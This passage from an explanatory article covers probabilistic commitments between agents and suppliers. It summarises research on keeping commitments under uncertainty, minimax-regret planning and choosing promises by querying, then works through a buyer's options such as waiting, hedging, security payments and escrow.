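| The gate is open for as little time as the promise allows | 0.01–0.4% | 0.01–22.7% |
| The gate is open for as much time as the promise allows | 2.7–38.1% | 4.8–50.0% |
| The chance of a change is spread over the whole period | 0.01–52.8% | 0.01–9.5% |

For promises to achieve something, the first assumption (the single branch) is easy to use and nearly always good enough, but no assumption was reliably good for promises to maintain something. Two more elaborate methods, which searched for the worst time for a change, also failed to solve the problem.

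Promises are more useful when they include more detail. In another test in the 2020 paper, the promiser also gave the chance that the gate would still be open at two points, after one step and halfway to the deadline. This greatly reduced losses from promises of maintenance, but made less difference to promises of achievement. The promiser has less freedom to change its plans, because it has to keep to the extra figures.

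A supplier might tell a buyer that it will hold capacity for four weeks with probability 0.8. If the supplier gives the capacity away in the first week, the buyer can look elsewhere. If it does so in the fourth, after the buyer has paid for laboratory tests and hired a lorry, the buyer loses much more. The buyer should ask how likely the capacity is to still be available at the end of each week, and delay as much of its own spending as it can.

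### Keeping faith when luck intervenes

A supplier that promises delivery with probability 0.9 will sometimes fail to deliver through bad luck. In this literature, a promiser has kept its commitment if its actions gave the promised result at least the promised probability, even if the result never happened.

This is a reasonable standard for a promiser, but the recipient can't check it from one delivery, because a supplier that truthfully stated a 90% chance of delivering would still fail one time in ten. If only six of ten deliveries arrive, either the supplier has been very unlucky or the 90% was wrong, since a true 90% would produce six or fewer only about 1.3% of the time. This calculation assumes that the deliveries are independent, so the evidence against the supplier is weaker if one long strike caused several of the failures.

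The standard becomes harder to apply when the promiser learns something while carrying out its promise. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty* (Zhang, Durfee and colleagues) considers an agent that learns from experience what its actions are worth and then wants to change its plan. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Singh and Durfee, 2017) extends the problem to an agent that knows only that it is in one of several possible environments. Its plan must meet the promised probability in all of them.

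The agent can't be required to maintain the original probability at every moment. Suppose a supplier promises delivery with probability 0.8. Its plan has a 75% chance of going well in the first week, after which delivery is 90% likely, and a 25% chance of going badly, after which delivery is only 50% likely. It has kept faith so far, because

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8.

If the first week goes badly, the supplier may be unable to restore the chance to 0.8. If it goes well, the supplier may be tempted to let the chance fall from 0.9 to 0.8, which would seem to keep its promise. But if it always did that, its overall chance of delivery would be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. Under the 2017 paper's rule, the supplier can therefore change its plan only if the new plan gives at least as high a chance of delivery as the old one would have given from that point. That chance must be at least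 0.9 after a good week and at least 0.5 after a bad one.

In the bad case, the supplier is still keeping its promise, but the probability of 0.5 is below the buyer's threshold. A buyer that hasn't paid yet should therefore ask for the current probability, even if it has no complaint about the supplier's conduct.

Within these limits, the 2017 method searches for the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and the most it could have received, while keeping its promise, if it had known its environment from the start. The researchers tested this with an agent that moves between two places, A and B, and has promised to finish in A. One action gives a known reward of 2 per step in A and 3 in B. Another gives an unknown reward, which may be 1, 3 or 5 in A, and 0, 2 or 4 in B. Moving gives no reward.

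| Method | Maximum regret over 5 steps | Over 13 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plan ahead, using what the agent will learn | 3 | 5 |
| Plan ahead without using what it will learn | 6 | 22 |
| Choose the least regrettable next action each time | 5 | 21 |
| Follow the best plan designed for a single environment | 7 | 31 |

Over 13 steps, the best method tries the unknown action once in each place, settles on whatever gives the highest reward, and returns to A in time. In its worst case, the unknown action gives a reward of only 1 in A and 0 in B. The agent then earns 28, while an agent that knew this would have earned 33 by going straight to B and using the known action. Once a task has at least seven steps, making it longer doesn't increase this regret of 5, because the agent has to explore only once.

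Recipients benefit too, because a promiser that can learn and still keep its word has less reason to refuse or break a promise. But the tests were small, and the method assumes that the true environment is among those the agent has considered.

### Asking for a better promise

A recipient doesn't have to accept the promiser's first offer of a time and probability. It usually wants an earlier time and a higher probability than the promiser prefers. In *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2021) studied how two agents that want to maximize their total reward can find a good compromise without telling each other everything they know.

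The promiser offers a short list of promises and states what each is worth to it. The recipient works out what each promise is worth to itself, adds the two figures, and picks the promise with the highest total. Suppose a supplier offers delivery by 10 June with probability 0.7, a promise worth 15 to the supplier, or by 17 June with probability 0.95, a promise worth 12 to it. The goods are worth 100 to the buyer on the first date and 90 on the second, and the price is 60.

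| Offer | Supplier's value | Buyer's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June, probability 0.7 | 15 | 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 | 25 |
| 17 June, probability 0.95 | 12 | 0.95 × 90 − 60 = 25.5 | 37.5 |

The buyer picks the later date, although it would have accepted the earlier one if the supplier had offered nothing else.

Comparing every possible time and probability to choose the list would take the promiser too long, but the paper shows that it needs to consider only a few probabilities for each time. As the promised probability rises, the promiser's value falls along a series of straight lines that get steeper, and the recipient's value rises along another series that also gets steeper. Their combined value on any one of the promiser's lines is therefore highest at one end, so the promiser needs to check only the probabilities where its lines start or end. In a simulated kitchen based on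 the video game *Overcooked*, it had to consider an average of 4.9 probabilities for each time, compared with 28 on a fine, evenly spaced grid.

In one kitchen problem, a chef promises to have chopped tomato ready for a waiter, but the chef also has to watch a pot, and the waiter has another customer. The researchers scored 50 versions of the problem on a scale where 0 was the result when the chef promised nothing and 100 was the result of a central planner that could see everything. Choosing from a list of two promises scored 99.6, and choosing from a list of five scored 99.8. A promise chosen at random scored 14.5, so most of the benefit came from choosing the right one.

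The method relies on honesty. In the June example, a selfish supplier that preferred the earlier offer could claim that the later one would cost it 20, so the later offer's total would appear to be 5.5 and the buyer would choose the earlier one. When the two sides' interests conflict, the buyer can still ask for a list, but it should choose using only its own column and negotiate the price separately.

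### Pay, wait, hedge, ask or demand security

The supplier in the earlier example has carried out three cheap steps, each of which an opportunist would have carried out with probability 0.8. The chance of shipment is 0.59, so the buyer shouldn't pay yet, but it has options besides walking away. Each figure below is the buyer's average gain before subtracting any cost of delay.

| Buyer's choice | Average gain |
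|---|---|
| Pay 60 now | −0.5 |
| Walk away | 0 |
| Order half the goods for 30 | −0.3 |
| Wait for one more cheap step, and pay only if the supplier keeps it | 2.9 |
| Require the supplier to pay the buyer 20 if it doesn't ship | 7.6 |
| Ask for one costly step first, and pay only if the supplier keeps it | 14.1 |
| Use an escrow holder that charges 3 | 20.8 |

Waiting helps because the buyer can avoid paying if the supplier misses the next step. If the supplier completes it, the chance of shipment rises to 0.63. But if delay costs the buyer more than 2.9, the buyer does better to withdraw than to wait.

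**Hedging** by ordering half the goods halves the average loss but doesn't turn it into a gain. It suits a buyer that can afford to lose 30 but not 60, or one that has no basis for estimating a probability and wants to limit its maximum regret. A buyer that orders a fraction *f* of the goods regrets 60*f* if the supplier fails and 40(1 − *f*) if it ships. The larger of these is smallest when *f* is 0.4, which limits the regret to 24.

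A buyer can also hedge with a second source, but that doesn't always justify taking more risk with the first. Suppose another seller is certain to provide the goods for 95. The buyer then has a guaranteed gain of 5, so the first supplier has to offer an average gain of more than 5. Even if the buyer can still use the second seller when the first fails, the threshold for relying on the first supplier rises from 0.6 to 60/95, or about 0.63.

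**Asking** helps if the buyer asks for an action that an opportunist would often refuse, rather than another promise. The costly step in the table is one an opportunist would take only 30% of the time, such as turning away another customer in a way the buyer can confirm. If the supplier takes that step, the chance of shipment rises to 0.80. An honest supplier may reasonably want payment for it, and the buyer could pay up to 14.1 for the whole test before it stopped being worthwhile.

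**Demanding security** reduces the loss from a broken promise. With the security payment of 20, the buyer's exposure falls to 40 and its threshold to 0.5. A selfish supplier still wouldn't ship, because it would end up with 40 by keeping the buyer's money and only 20 by shipping. Paying can still be worthwhile for the buyer, since the average gain is calculated on the assumption that every opportunist will cheat. Someone other than the supplier must already hold the security payment, because the supplier could also break a promise to pay it later.

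Escrow does best here even if opportunists still don't ship, though the figure doesn't account for mistakes by the escrow holder. An honest supplier may refuse escrow because it needs the 60 to buy steel. The buyer could then offer to pay the steel merchant directly, so that a dishonest supplier would get steel it had to resell, rather than cash.
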